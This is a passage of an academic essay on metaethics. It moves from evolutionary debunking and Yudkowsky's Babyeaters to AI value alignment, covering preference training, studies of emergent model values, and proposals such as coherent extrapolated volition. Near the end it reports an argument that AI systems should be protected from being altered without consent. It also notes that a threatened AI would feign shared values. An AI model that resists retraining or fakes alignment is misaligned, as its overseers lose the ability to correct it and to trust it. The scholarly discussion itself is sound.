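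Yudkowsky thinks that for a human being, "right" stands for a much longer standard. It includes whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice was done, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them, so her present opinions only approximate it. People apply this standard constantly, even though nobody could write all of it down.

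He compares rightness to a remainder in arithmetic. If someone's brain automatically registered the remainder when a group of objects is divided by five, seventeen stones and two stones would seem alike to her in some way, even if she couldn't count. She would be correct to say that the two groups share this likeness, and incorrect to say it of seventeen stones and three, even though the likeness isn't an extra physical ingredient of the stones.

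"Right" names this particular standard, not whatever the person acting happens to value. Yudkowsky says that if somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them still wouldn't be right, because what is right depends on whether people die, not on what he wants. The same holds if evolution had given us different values. Lion-like humans would have wanted to kill infants, but doing so still wouldn't have been right, because the infants would have died.

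In an old riddle, a dog would still have four legs if people called its tail a leg, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one. Similarly, if humans were more like lions, they might have used the word "right" for killing infants, but when we ask whether those killings would be right, we are using the word as it is used in our language.

Yudkowsky doesn't rely on the bridge principle that whatever evolution yields is right. He denies that people should do what evolution programmed them to do, or even that they should trust their moral intuitions in general. Someone who feels disgust at interracial marriage can reject the feeling because the marriage hurts nobody and both partners want it. Evolution explains why people care about hurt and consent, but it isn't itself a consideration in their moral standard.

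He also has an answer to Moore's open question. If "good" stands for a long list that includes happiness, there is little to explain about why happiness is good. The question feels open because nobody can spell out the list. This reasonably explains why a true identity might not be obvious, but it doesn't show that the identity is true. A realist can still say that our list might contain mistakes that no argument would lead us to notice.

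### David Lewis and the two readings

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a related theory in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), roughly that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value them. Conditions are ideal when we imagine as fully as possible what the thing would be like.

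The word "we" in the test question is ambiguous. Suppose Ash beat Birch in an election and is now mayor. Someone says, "If Birch had won, the mayor would have been disappointed." This is true if "the mayor" means Ash, who holds the office, and false if it means whoever would have held it. Philosophers call the first reading rigid because the term refers to the same person even when the speaker describes a situation in which someone else is mayor.

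Lewis's "we" can similarly mean people with our actual dispositions, or people with whatever dispositions they have in the situation under discussion. Assume that lion-like humans would go on valuing infanticide however vividly they imagined it. If we extend Lewis's theory from value to rightness, infanticide gets these verdicts:

| Speaker | Society the speaker is judging | Rigid reading | Non-rigid reading |
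|---|---|---|---|
| One of us | Ours | Wrong | Wrong |
| One of us | Lion-like | Wrong | Right |
| A lion-like human | Lion-like | Right | Right |
| A lion-like human | Ours | Right | Wrong |

On the non-rigid reading, whether infanticide is right depends on the society being discussed, so it would have been right if humans had evolved like lions. On the rigid reading, it depends on who is speaking. We can truthfully say that infanticide would still have been wrong, but a lion-like human could just as truthfully say that it is right everywhere, including among us.

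Yudkowsky's account is close to the rigid reading. Lewis thought that reading "we" rigidly made the worry about contingency harder to express but didn't remove it. He seems to be right. Someone troubled that our values might have been different won't be comforted to learn that the sentence "if we had evolved like lions, infanticide would have been right" is false. She can say instead that if we had evolved like lions, we would have called infanticide "right" and been speaking the truth.

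### Do we disagree with the Babyeaters?

Critics can therefore object that the rigid reading only relabels morality's dependence on our values. Humans say that eating children is wrong whatever anyone values, but Babyeaters can say the same about mercy, using their own word, and each species is right by its own standard.

Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry but doesn't think it matters. Another species he invented, the Pebblesorters, cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose size is a prime number. They would gladly break up a heap of 38 to make two heaps of 19. If we call whatever they pursue "p-right", then breaking up the heap is p-right but not especially right, and saving a child is right but not p-right. Humans and Pebblesorters can agree about all of this, so neither is mistaken, because they are talking about different things. By the same reasoning, translating the Babyeaters'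 word as "good" is misleading.

Someone might still ask whether we should do what is right or what is p-right. Yudkowsky answers that "should", like "right", is our word, so we should do what is right. He says he prefers the human standard because it is right, not because it is human. He admits that this is a kind of loop and that no argument could persuade every possible mind. But he sees no way to judge our standard without using some standard, and no reason to use a worse one than the best we have.

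With this reply, Yudkowsky can consistently and sincerely say that humans are better than Babyeaters. But it also means that any species with a stable standard will rate itself highest by that standard, like the people who scored their answers to the twenty moral questions by their own values. The reply gives critics no reason to trust our standard over the Babyeaters', and Yudkowsky thinks no such reason exists.

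His view is also hard to place in the usual categories. Taken literally, it makes the wrongness of infanticide stance-independent, since infanticide would be wrong whatever anyone's attitudes were. But our attitudes determine which standard the word "wrong" refers to, and his view lacks what most realists want, a further fact that makes that standard the correct one.

Saying that the two species are talking about different things also has a drawback. The human crew are horrified and seem to think the Babyeaters are *mistaken*, but on Yudkowsky's account the two species want incompatible things without contradicting each other. Horgan and Timmons found a similar result hard to believe about Moral Twin Earth. It may be easier to accept about crystalline aliens than about other people. Yudkowsky expects most humans to share enough psychology that their disagreements are real. If three people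 find a pie, for instance, the idea of giving each a third will occur to all of them. But he allows that two people's standards might still differ after they had learned every relevant fact and thought for a million years. If a slaveholder and an abolitionist differed in this way, neither would have been wrong by his own standard, and they would have been talking about different things.

Moral persuasion also becomes difficult to explain. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about Yudkowsky's views, points out that an antirealist can easily make sense of helping people see what follows from their own values. But someone who wants a Babyeater to value mercy for its own sake can't appeal to anything the Babyeater already cares about, if its values are as coherent as the story suggests. Changing its mind would then look more like giving it a pill than reasoning with it. Young children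 raise the same problem, because they don't yet have settled values for their parents to appeal to.

The novelist C. S. Lewis thought that only a belief in objective value could separate teaching from conditioning. Carlsmith thinks Lewis was too pessimistic. He adds that even if Lewis was right about the consequences of giving up that belief, unwelcome consequences are not evidence that objective values exist. Darwin's reviewers made the same mistake if they treated the danger to society as evidence against his account of the moral sense.

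### Why expect good values from a process that has none?

Some people who discuss the Babyeaters use them to make a broader argument. Evolution has no values, yet it determined the values of its products. It might have produced Babyeaters just as it produced us, so we can't expect such a process to produce good values just because it has no bias of its own. If we do expect good values, this is usually because we expect them to resemble ours. But then we are judging by our own moral intuitions, and mentioning the process adds nothing.

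One reply is that the world might supply the standard. Any intelligent agent that learned enough would discover that some creatures are conscious, and it might come to care about them. But the Babyeaters know that their children are conscious and eat them anyway. They are fictional and so aren't evidence, but many human torturers have also known that their victims could feel pain, and chose torture for that reason.

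The argument is sound, but it doesn't refute realism. Our intuitions may be our only way to find out which values are good, but that doesn't mean they make those values good. The difficulty for realists is that lion-like humans would have had different intuitions and would have trusted them as much as we trust ours.

Mogensen regards this as the most serious threat that evolution poses to our moral beliefs. He thinks a realist can acceptably hold that our beliefs are true by coincidence, but he is troubled that our moral outlook may reflect accidents of ancestry, as a whale's tail does. He compares this with "contingency anxiety", his term for the unease people feel when they learn that they hold a belief only because of their parents or the culture they grew up in. He argues that whether they should give up the belief depends on how much weight they should give to disagreement. In his view,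 nobody may treat her own moral intuitions as more trustworthy than other people's simply because they are hers.

A realist might reply that imaginary opponents shouldn't bother anyone, since we can imagine creatures who disagree about anything, including whether two and two make four. But we have no idea how evolution could have produced successful creatures who were bad at counting small numbers of predators, whereas lions show that it can produce successful creatures who commit infanticide. The realist could also say that lion-like humans would be poor judges of infanticide. That may well be true, but unless she can point to some other defect in their thinking, her only evidence for it is that they approve of infanticide.

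Yudkowsky's view has the advantage that the existence of lion-like humans would give us no reason to doubt ourselves. If they would have meant something else by "right", they wouldn't have disagreed with us. Realists can say that lion-like humans would have been mistaken about infanticide, but then they have to explain why we aren't the mistaken ones.

### Error theory

Error theorists think we and the lion-like humans would both be mistaken. J. L. Mackie gave the best-known defence of this view in *Ethics* (1977). He thought ordinary moral claims are meant to describe values that exist independently of anyone's attitudes and that, by their nature, prescribe how people should act. He denied that any such values exist, for two main reasons.

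Mackie's first reason for denying that objective values exist is that they would be very strange. Knowing about one would by itself tell a person what to do, unlike knowing about a mountain or an electric charge, and we would need a special faculty to detect it. His second reason is that moral codes vary between societies, and different ways of life explain this variation better than different degrees of insight. Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. Lion-like humans would likewise have approved of infanticide because they lived by it, and an error theorist would give the same kind of explanation for why we condemn it.

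According to error theory, infanticide would have been neither right nor wrong, and it isn't wrong now. Error theorists usually don't conclude that it is morally permitted, because "permitted" is a moral term too. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people who become nihilists because they can't find moral labels attached to things in the physical world are confusing a missing label with a label that gives something a value of zero. He agrees with Mackie that there are no such labels, but denies that moral claims ever depended on them.

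Who is right about this depends partly on how much people can change their minds about a subject without abandoning it. Chemists kept the word "atom", which originally meant something indivisible, after physicists had split one. But when people stopped believing in magic, most concluded there had never been witches. David Lewis thought morality was somewhere in between. He said that Mackie was strictly right, because nothing could meet all the conditions we place on values, but that what we are disposed to value comes close enough to deserve the name in a looser sense.

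The philosopher Richard Joyce thinks moral terms are more like "witch". In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), he compares them with the Polynesian term *tapu*. Calling something *tapu* implies that it carries pollution that can spread by contact, so a person who doesn't believe in this pollution should stop calling things *tapu*. Joyce thinks moral terms similarly imply that people have reasons to behave in certain ways regardless of what they want, and he thinks no such reasons exist.

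Evolution gives error theorists a further argument, because it can explain why people hold moral beliefs even if none are true. Mogensen reports that the philosopher Michael Ruse called morality "a collective illusion foisted upon us by our genes" in 1986. Joyce reached a more cautious conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines that you believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that causes people to believe this. The belief may be true, but you should suspend it until you find evidence. Joyce thinks that learning the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs should likewise lead us to suspend them until we find evidence for them.

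Joyce's pill gives you a belief about Napoleon, but taking it doesn't change what Napoleon did. On Yudkowsky's account, by contrast, a pill that gave someone a lion's values would also change what she meant by "right", so her new beliefs needn't be false. Joyce's argument is therefore strong against anyone who thinks moral facts are as independent of our values as Napoleon's defeat is. Street accepts a similar argument but directs it only at realists, whereas Joyce thinks it undermines moral beliefs in general.

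Error theorists needn't behave any worse than other people. Mackie thought societies should keep a moral code because they need one, and he recommended a fairly conventional one. Joyce suggests treating morality as a useful fiction. A man who wants to get fit may tell himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups, although he knows forty-nine would do no harm, because the thought stops him from making excuses. A moral fiction could strengthen people's resolve in the same way. But lion-like humans could have had a useful fiction in which killing infants was a duty. Joyce could dislike their fiction and campaign against it, but he couldn't say it was any less true than ours.

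### Expressivism

Expressivists agree with error theorists that we don't need independent moral facts to explain moral judgement, but they deny that anyone is making a mistake. If "infanticide is wrong" expresses opposition to infanticide, it can do so in a world without objective values.

Simon Blackburn discusses a case much like the lion question. Suppose someone says that if people had approved of kicking dogs, kicking dogs would have been right. Expressivists can reject this claim, even though they explain moral judgements in terms of attitudes. Blackburn replies that it is a moral claim, and a bad one, because the speaker is recommending that we judge kicking dogs by people's feelings about it, when we should be thinking about the pain it causes the dogs. He opposes kicking dogs whatever people feel about it, so he says it would still have been wrong. In the same way, an expressivist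 can say that infanticide would have been wrong if humans had evolved like lions, because it would still have killed infants.

Allan Gibbard reaches the same answer by a different argument. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he treats judgements about what to do as plans, including plans for situations the planner will never be in. When you judge that a lion-like man ought not to kill an infant, you are roughly planning not to kill it if you were ever in his position, with his impulses. You probably wouldn't follow the plan if you had those impulses, but people do make plans like this. Someone who hands her car keys to a friend before a party is planning for a time when she may be drunk and want to drive. Her plan doesn't depend on whether she will still agree with it then.

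Expressivists can also call moral claims true. On a minimal view of truth, "it is true that infanticide is wrong" means no more than "infanticide is wrong", so anyone willing to say the second can say the first. Mogensen notes that Blackburn and Gibbard also accept that people have moral beliefs, in an equally minimal sense, and try to explain how those beliefs can be justified. Older noncognitivists generally denied that people have moral beliefs.

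The lion question also raises a technical problem for expressivists, because it is about a conditional. The philosopher Peter Geach pointed out in the 1960s that people can use moral words without expressing the corresponding attitude. Someone who says "if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" hasn't condemned lying. But if she adds that lying *is* wrong, it follows that getting her brother to lie is wrong, so "wrong" should mean the same in both sentences.

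Blackburn at first suggested that the conditional expresses disapproval of opposing lies while tolerating getting one's brother to tell them. Critics replied that someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion contradicts herself, whereas Blackburn's account shows only that he disapproves of her character. Gibbard answers that accepting the conditional rules out certain combinations of plans, and that plans can be inconsistent with each other much as beliefs can. Philosophers still disagree about whether he can explain what makes two plans inconsistent without assuming what he set out to explain.

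Expressivism explains moral disagreement better than Yudkowsky's theory does. On Blackburn's view, moral disagreement is a conflict of attitudes, so humans who oppose infanticide and lion-like humans who favour it disagree even if their moral words refer to different things. Two people can disagree about where to have dinner in the same way, by wanting to go to different restaurants.

But this success may bring back Street's dilemma. If Blackburn says that infanticide would have been wrong whatever people's attitudes were, Street can ask why evolution gave us the attitudes that match. Mogensen mentions a continuing debate about this, including a challenge from Street and a reply by Gibbard, both in 2011. Blackburn can answer that evolution made us care about infants, and that it is right to care about them. This is a moral judgement, so he relies on the attitudes in question. Realists who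 appeal to a third factor do much the same. An expressivist can add that he never promised an explanation from outside our moral outlook, but then he can't offer any reassurance from outside it.

Here is how each position answers the question, again assuming that lion-like humans would go on approving of infanticide after reflection:

| Position | Would infanticide have been right? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
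| Non-naturalist realism | No. Lion-like humans would have been mistaken. | It has to explain why our evolutionary history led to the truth and theirs didn't. |
| Railton's naturalism | No, because the infants' interests count as much as anyone's. | Infants can't rebel, so nothing might ever push the society towards the truth. |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | No, because anyone who values anything must value humanity in everyone. | The step from one's own humanity to other people's is doubtful, and infants can't yet make reflective choices. |
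| Street's constructivism | Yes, for anyone whose values as a whole supported it. | It can't say that lion-like humans would have been mistaken. |
| Obligation consists in what the process yields | Yes, if the process left people judging that they ought to do it. | Any cruelty that a process teaches people to regard as a duty becomes one. |
| David Lewis's theory, non-rigid reading | Yes, if they would have valued it under ideal conditions. | A change in people's dispositions can make terrible things good. |
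| Yudkowsky's theory, or the rigid reading | No, because "right" refers to the standard that our own values fix. | Lion-like humans could truthfully call infanticide "right" in their sense, and wouldn't be disagreeing with us. |
| Error theory | No, but it wouldn't have been wrong either. | It isn't true that infanticide is wrong now. |
| Expressivism | No, which expresses the speaker's opposition to infanticide even in that case. | It can defend our attitudes against theirs only by relying on our attitudes. |

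## What the training of AI systems shows

AI developers can train the same system twice with different feedback and compare the results. Nobody can rerun human evolution in this way to see whether people would have ended up approving of infanticide. Developers can also keep a record of the feedback, whereas biologists have to work out from scattered evidence what selection favoured in our ancestors.

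### How preference training works

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict how an enormous quantity of text continues. Developers then usually train it on people's preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

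The reward model normally relies on this formula:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here *d* is the reward for answer A minus the reward for answer B, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of *d*. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 1/2.

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. Answer A recommends telling her, and answer B recommends keeping quiet. If 75% of raters prefer A, the odds are three to one and the best-fitting value of *d* is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the developers replace these raters with a group in which only 25% prefer A, *d* becomes −1.10. Training will then push the model towards keeping quiet as efficiently as it would have pushed it towards telling. Like the replicator equation, the formula has no term for whether a moral view is correct.

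The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. If both answers recommended humiliating a friend, the raters would still have to choose one, and the formula would give that answer the higher reward.

Scoring each answer with a single number can also hide disagreement among raters. Suppose raters fall into three equal groups, which rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No three numbers can reproduce this pattern. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, which is also what it would give if the raters had chosen at random.

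The moral content has to come from somewhere else, such as the raters. Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that raters are seldom experts in ethics and may reward an answer for sounding confident or being neatly laid out. A rater may choose an answer out of deep conviction, on a whim, or because he misread the other one. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that the recorded choice looks the same in each case, and that collecting more choices doesn't settle what anyone ought to choose.

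Developers can also give a model written principles. In "constitutional AI", a method pioneered by Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. But somebody has to choose the list, and Spizzirri notes that an instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't resolve the conflict between the two. Some moral content probably enters even earlier. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that a model can learn moral concepts from ordinary text, without anyone labelling examples as right or wrong. People wrote most of that text, so this content also comes from humans.

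### Copying people's judgements

If people supply the moral content, a developer may treat a large enough sample of their opinions as an authority. Delphi, an experimental system, learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly by educated crowd workers in the United States. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected that it was presented as a future source of moral judgement when it only represented what those workers thought.

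*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) calls this kind of copying "mimetic". Its plainest example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist abuse. Taking a vote would filter out some abuse, but votes can go badly wrong. In 1838, Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote. Copying people is justified only if another bridge principle is true, namely that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues doubt it, since people don't even want all the values they see in one another.

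Some would prefer to anchor a machine to values such as honesty, or to formal tests. One test is whether a person could rationally believe that he would still get what he wants if everyone with his reasons acted the same way. A man who steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test, because the shop would install security if everyone with those reasons stole. A machine could therefore classify the theft as wrong without relying on anybody's intuitions about stealing. It would still need the premise that failing the test makes an action wrong, which its designers would have chosen.

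### Do separately trained models agree?

If models from rival companies arrived at the same moral judgements, their agreement would be weak evidence for moral realism by itself. A realist might hope it was like mathematicians in different countries arriving at the same theorems, but models can also agree because they match the same raters. Suppose two models each match the raters on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Both match the raters on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Both differ from the raters on another 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, where they must give the same answer because only one other answer is possible. The models therefore agree on 82% of the questions. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the raters are right, so the models would agree just as often if every rater had believed that revenge was a duty.

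*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 short moral scenarios in English. Three people from a pool of five also judged each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of the human judges on 88.3% to 88.9% of the scenarios. If their errors had been independent, these models would have agreed with one another about 80% of the time. They actually agreed 91.2% of the time, more often than the human judges agreed among themselves (88.1%).

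The excess is easier to see in the errors. Two models disagree on a yes-or-no question only when exactly one of them departs from the human majority. An agreement rate of 91.2% therefore implies that both models in a typical pair departed from the majority on about 7% of the scenarios. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 1.3%.

One of the scenarios makes it hard to accept, as a general explanation, that the models were right and the people wrong, though this is possible in principle and Machidon and colleagues don't treat the majority of three people as the moral truth. In that scenario, a man thinks he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the human judges found this reasonable, and all three of these models found it unreasonable. The models seem to apply a stricter notion of what one person owes another, which they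 could have learned from similar text or similar raters. Like the witnesses who saw the getaway car, the models provide independent support only if they didn't all get their answer from the same place.

People and models can also agree on an answer but give different reasons for it. In another scenario, someone says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. The people and the models all rejected this excuse. Two of the three human judges classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model classified it as morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. Across the scenarios about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of the time), while the three commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The reasons a model states may not be what produced its answer, so these results may show only a difference in stated reasons.

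Other evidence counts against convergence. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. He found that models relied on different concerns from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and that these differences grew as models became more capable. Models may well agree about which excuses are bad but give different weight to loyalty. A realist who cites the agreement as evidence would have to explain why the disagreement doesn't count against realism.

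### Values that nobody specified

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that developers hadn't deliberately put into their models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then made 23 models choose between two of these outcomes at a time, and repeated each question with the order reversed.

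One sign of coherent preferences is the absence of cycles, in which a model chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers do. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the rate was below 1%. Larger models' preferences also resembled one another more closely, and the researchers suspect that this is because the models' training texts overlap.

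Some of these coherent preferences were alarming. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices between different numbers of lives, and used it to calculate how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's. OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended this.

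These figures need some caution because they come from forced answers to strange questions, and a model that picks "A" in a questionnaire might act differently elsewhere. The rankings predict some behaviour, but far from all of it. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option they had ranked highest a little over 60% of the time.

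Stability would not make the ranking correct, just as it does not make the mixed outcome of the cake game fair. Street could add that GPT-4o's values, if it has any, may conflict. Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny preferring one country's people over another's if asked directly. No one knows whether the denial or the ranking would withstand scrutiny.

The researchers also tried to change a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly using US census profiles and trained the model to match the assembly's choices. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside the training set. An assembly is probably a better source of values than whatever a model happens to pick up from its training text, because a fair procedure should count everyone, but that reason didn't come from the training.

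### Two instructions for a powerful AI

Developers who distrust both the raters and themselves might tell an AI to work out the right values for itself. Bostrom compares two such instructions in *Superintelligence*. One is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, wherever those idealised wishes agree. The other is to do what is morally right.

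Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish alignment targets that describe people's psychology or a procedure from those that use a moral term. Coherent extrapolated volition is the first kind, since an AI could in principle carry it out without knowing what "right" means. The instruction to do what is right is the second kind, and the AI has to discover what it requires.

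For a realist, the two instructions diverge if ideal reflection would leave people with a moral mistake. An AI that extrapolated the wishes of lion-like humans would presumably help them kill infants, whereas one that did what was right would refuse if infanticide is wrong whatever anyone wants. The instructions can also diverge when people make no moral mistake. Bostrom worries that if morality requires as much pleasure as possible, an AI that did the right thing might replace humanity with something that enjoys itself more. People might understand after reflection that this was right and still not want it. He therefore considers a compromise in which the AI does what humanity would want as long as that is morally permissible.

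On other views, the gap is smaller or takes a different form. If "right" refers to a standard set by our own values, as Yudkowsky thinks, extrapolating those values is a sensible way to find out what is right. Street would agree that reflection can show people what their values support, but on her view each person has their own reasons, while coherent extrapolated volition keeps only the wishes on which people's ideal selves agree. If error theory is correct, the instruction to do what is right has no content, and the AI can act only on the instruction to follow our extrapolated volition.

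The instructions may also differ less in practice than in theory. The obvious starting point for an AI that tries to discover what is right is what people have written and said about morality. Unless it finds another way to access moral facts, it will be refining human judgements, as the other AI does. Even if it found one, its developers would have as much trouble confirming its discoveries as those of Frank and Klincewicz's "moral microscope".

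### Debunking arguments and alignment

Evolutionary debunking arguments make it harder to choose an AI's instructions. If evolution left us with deeply mistaken values that we can't correct, we don't know which values to give it. Dale and Saad argue that we can't avoid this problem by telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because we would be relying on the judgement that an AI *should* do this, and the debunking argument undermines that judgement too.

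They also doubt that constructivism provides an escape. Like a realist who turns Street's argument against her own view, they point out that evolution might have misled us about constructivism too. And even if constructivism is true, facts about evolution can count against particular moral beliefs. Suppose a woman believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she reflected with full knowledge of how evolution shaped it. Constructivism then implies that her belief is mistaken. This seems correct, but it would be a serious problem for constructivists only if reflection removed nearly all moral beliefs, since their view always allowed that it would remove some.

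Debunking arguments might also change an AI's values after its developers thought they had finished. Dale and Saad think that developers couldn't reliably hide these arguments from a capable system, which might notice the censorship and infer that the arguments were good. Teaching the system to respond to them is also risky. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against outsiders because that prejudice has tribal origins might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family. It could also apply the argument to its own values, since it would know that they came from people who were shaped by natural selection and who often influence others without regard to truth.

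One proposed precaution is to give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. In an illustration of the proposal, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who puts duties ahead of consequences) and a defender of common sense. They are given fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary explanation unconnected with moral truth. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against is enough to prevent the killing. The copies are not told that the person is imaginary.

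This would protect against an argument that persuades only some of the members. It would protect less against mistakes that they all share, and the results of Machidon and colleagues suggest that even models from three different companies share many of their departures from human judgement. Three copies of one model may share more. Dale and Saad mention that developers could vary the members' design and training data. That would help, but nearly all the available text comes from people with much the same evolutionary history.

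### When does a machine's behaviour count as moral?

So far, the machines' outputs have counted as moral judgements only in the sense that they use moral words. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) proposes a test for reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to maximise reward. By this test, we can classify a program's behaviour as moral or immoral only if a separate reward function represents morality. An action is then morally right if it belongs to the course of action that earns the most reward under that function.

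Knoks and Slavkovik apply this to a version of Pac-Man in which the program learned from demonstrations to avoid eating ghosts, although eating frightened ghosts normally scores 200 points. The rewards it inferred combined sparing ghosts with ordinary aims of the game, such as eating dots. They conclude that there is no principled basis for calling this Pac-Man's behaviour moral, no matter how many ghosts it spares.

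In another experiment, "Cake or Death", a program can bake people a cake or kill three of them, but it isn't told which is ethical. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice earns nothing. The program can also ask a companion which is ethical, without penalty. If the two possibilities are equally likely, baking at once earns 0.5 on average, killing at once earns 1.5, and asking first earns 2. The experiment's designers considered asking first the sensible policy. But if the companion answers "kill", the program kills three people, which is morally best under its reward function. Knoks and Slavkovik call the underlying moral theory very odd, but the experiment passes their test because it has a separate ethical reward function.

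Their test therefore shows what a designer *treats* as morality, but not whether the designer is right. Calling a reward function "moral" doesn't make it correct. The test may also be too strict. A father who feeds his daughter probably has mixed motives, and natural selection certainly didn't select for morality separately, but we can still say that he acted well. The standard we judge him by need not be a separate part of his mind. If so, people could judge Pac-Man by an outside standard too.

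Knoks and Slavkovik are more persuasive when they argue that a single number can't represent separate moral reasons. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and sees a child drowning should save the child, but the promise still counts, which is why she owes her friend an apology. A total score records that saving the child is the better choice, but not that two different reasons were involved. Some designers use several reward functions in a fixed order of importance. This keeps the reasons separate, but it implies that one kind of reason always outranks another, and most philosophers think the order depends on the situation.

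### An AI's own ethics

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets three conditions for a system's ethics to belong to the system instead of its designers. The system must be able to derive moral principles and not just produce moral judgements, intend to act on those principles, and be able to revise them when it finds inconsistencies. A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians because of its programming meets none of these conditions. Lu thinks current language models meet none of them either, because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next word and their values depend on what engineers decided to train.

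Lu's reason for excluding language models is open to question. Sekatskaya argues that this kind of reasoning confuses the task a system was trained on with the way it performs the task. Predicting the next word of a moral argument might require something that works like following the argument. Evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet people can reason about ethics. Lu's other reason would rule out many human values too, if originating in somebody else's decisions is enough to disqualify a value. Parents decide what to teach their children, but we don't usually say that a grown woman's honesty belongs to her parents. It counts as hers because she can examine it and would keep it, which is Lu's third condition.

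Lu supports his conditions by comparing two game-playing programs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching huge numbers of moves using rules that people had given it. AlphaGo and its successors learned the board game Go partly by playing against themselves, and found strategies that professional players later studied. Lu thinks we can credit AlphaGo with understanding Go, and that a machine could similarly develop moral principles that people might learn from.

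The comparison with AlphaGo shows how a machine's ethics could be original, but not how it could be correct. The rules of Go settle who has won, so anyone could check that AlphaGo's strange moves were good. If a machine announced that promises made on Tuesdays don't count, nobody could test that principle against rival principles in the same way. Lu doesn't claim otherwise. His three conditions concern whose ethics it is rather than whether it is correct, and the Babyeaters would meet all of them.

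### Natural alignment

Sekatskaya is more hopeful that an AI could come to share our values without anyone forcing it to. She describes two ways this "natural alignment" could happen. If moral realism is true, an AI might discover moral truths as it discovers theorems. If realism is false, intelligent beings that must cooperate might still arrive at similar norms, much as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. For instance, a social species, whatever its members were made of, would probably die out if it let them kill one another freely.

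She puts the chance of alignment through realism no higher than "decent", because nobody knows how people discover moral truths, let alone how a machine would. She also accepts that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it. An AI that did discover the moral truth might not do as we wish, since it would be obliged to disobey any instructions that conflicted with its discovery. A realist should welcome this, but the developers would need to know whether the AI had found a moral truth or made a mistake, and its disobedience alone wouldn't show which.

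A familiar objection to the argument from cooperation is that cooperation need not produce good values. In the cake game, the same pressures can lead to equal division or to a population of modest and greedy players, and the Babyeaters cooperate very well. A rule against killing members of one's own group also doesn't protect outsiders, and humans might be outsiders to a society of machines. Sekatskaya herself restricts the argument to agents for whom cooperation remains mutually beneficial, which would exclude an AI that no longer needed people.

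She considers a related objection. People can't easily remove their moral sense, but an AI that controlled its own computers could delete whatever made it care about humans, and it might have no reason not to. She answers by imagining a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us from caring about babies and might make us enjoy killing them. Most of us would refuse the pill, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because we already care about babies. An AI that identified with its concern for people would have the same reason to keep it. She thinks this could happen only if the AI were a free agent and had legal rights, including protection from being altered without its consent. An AI whose makers threatened to retrain it would only pretend to share their values.

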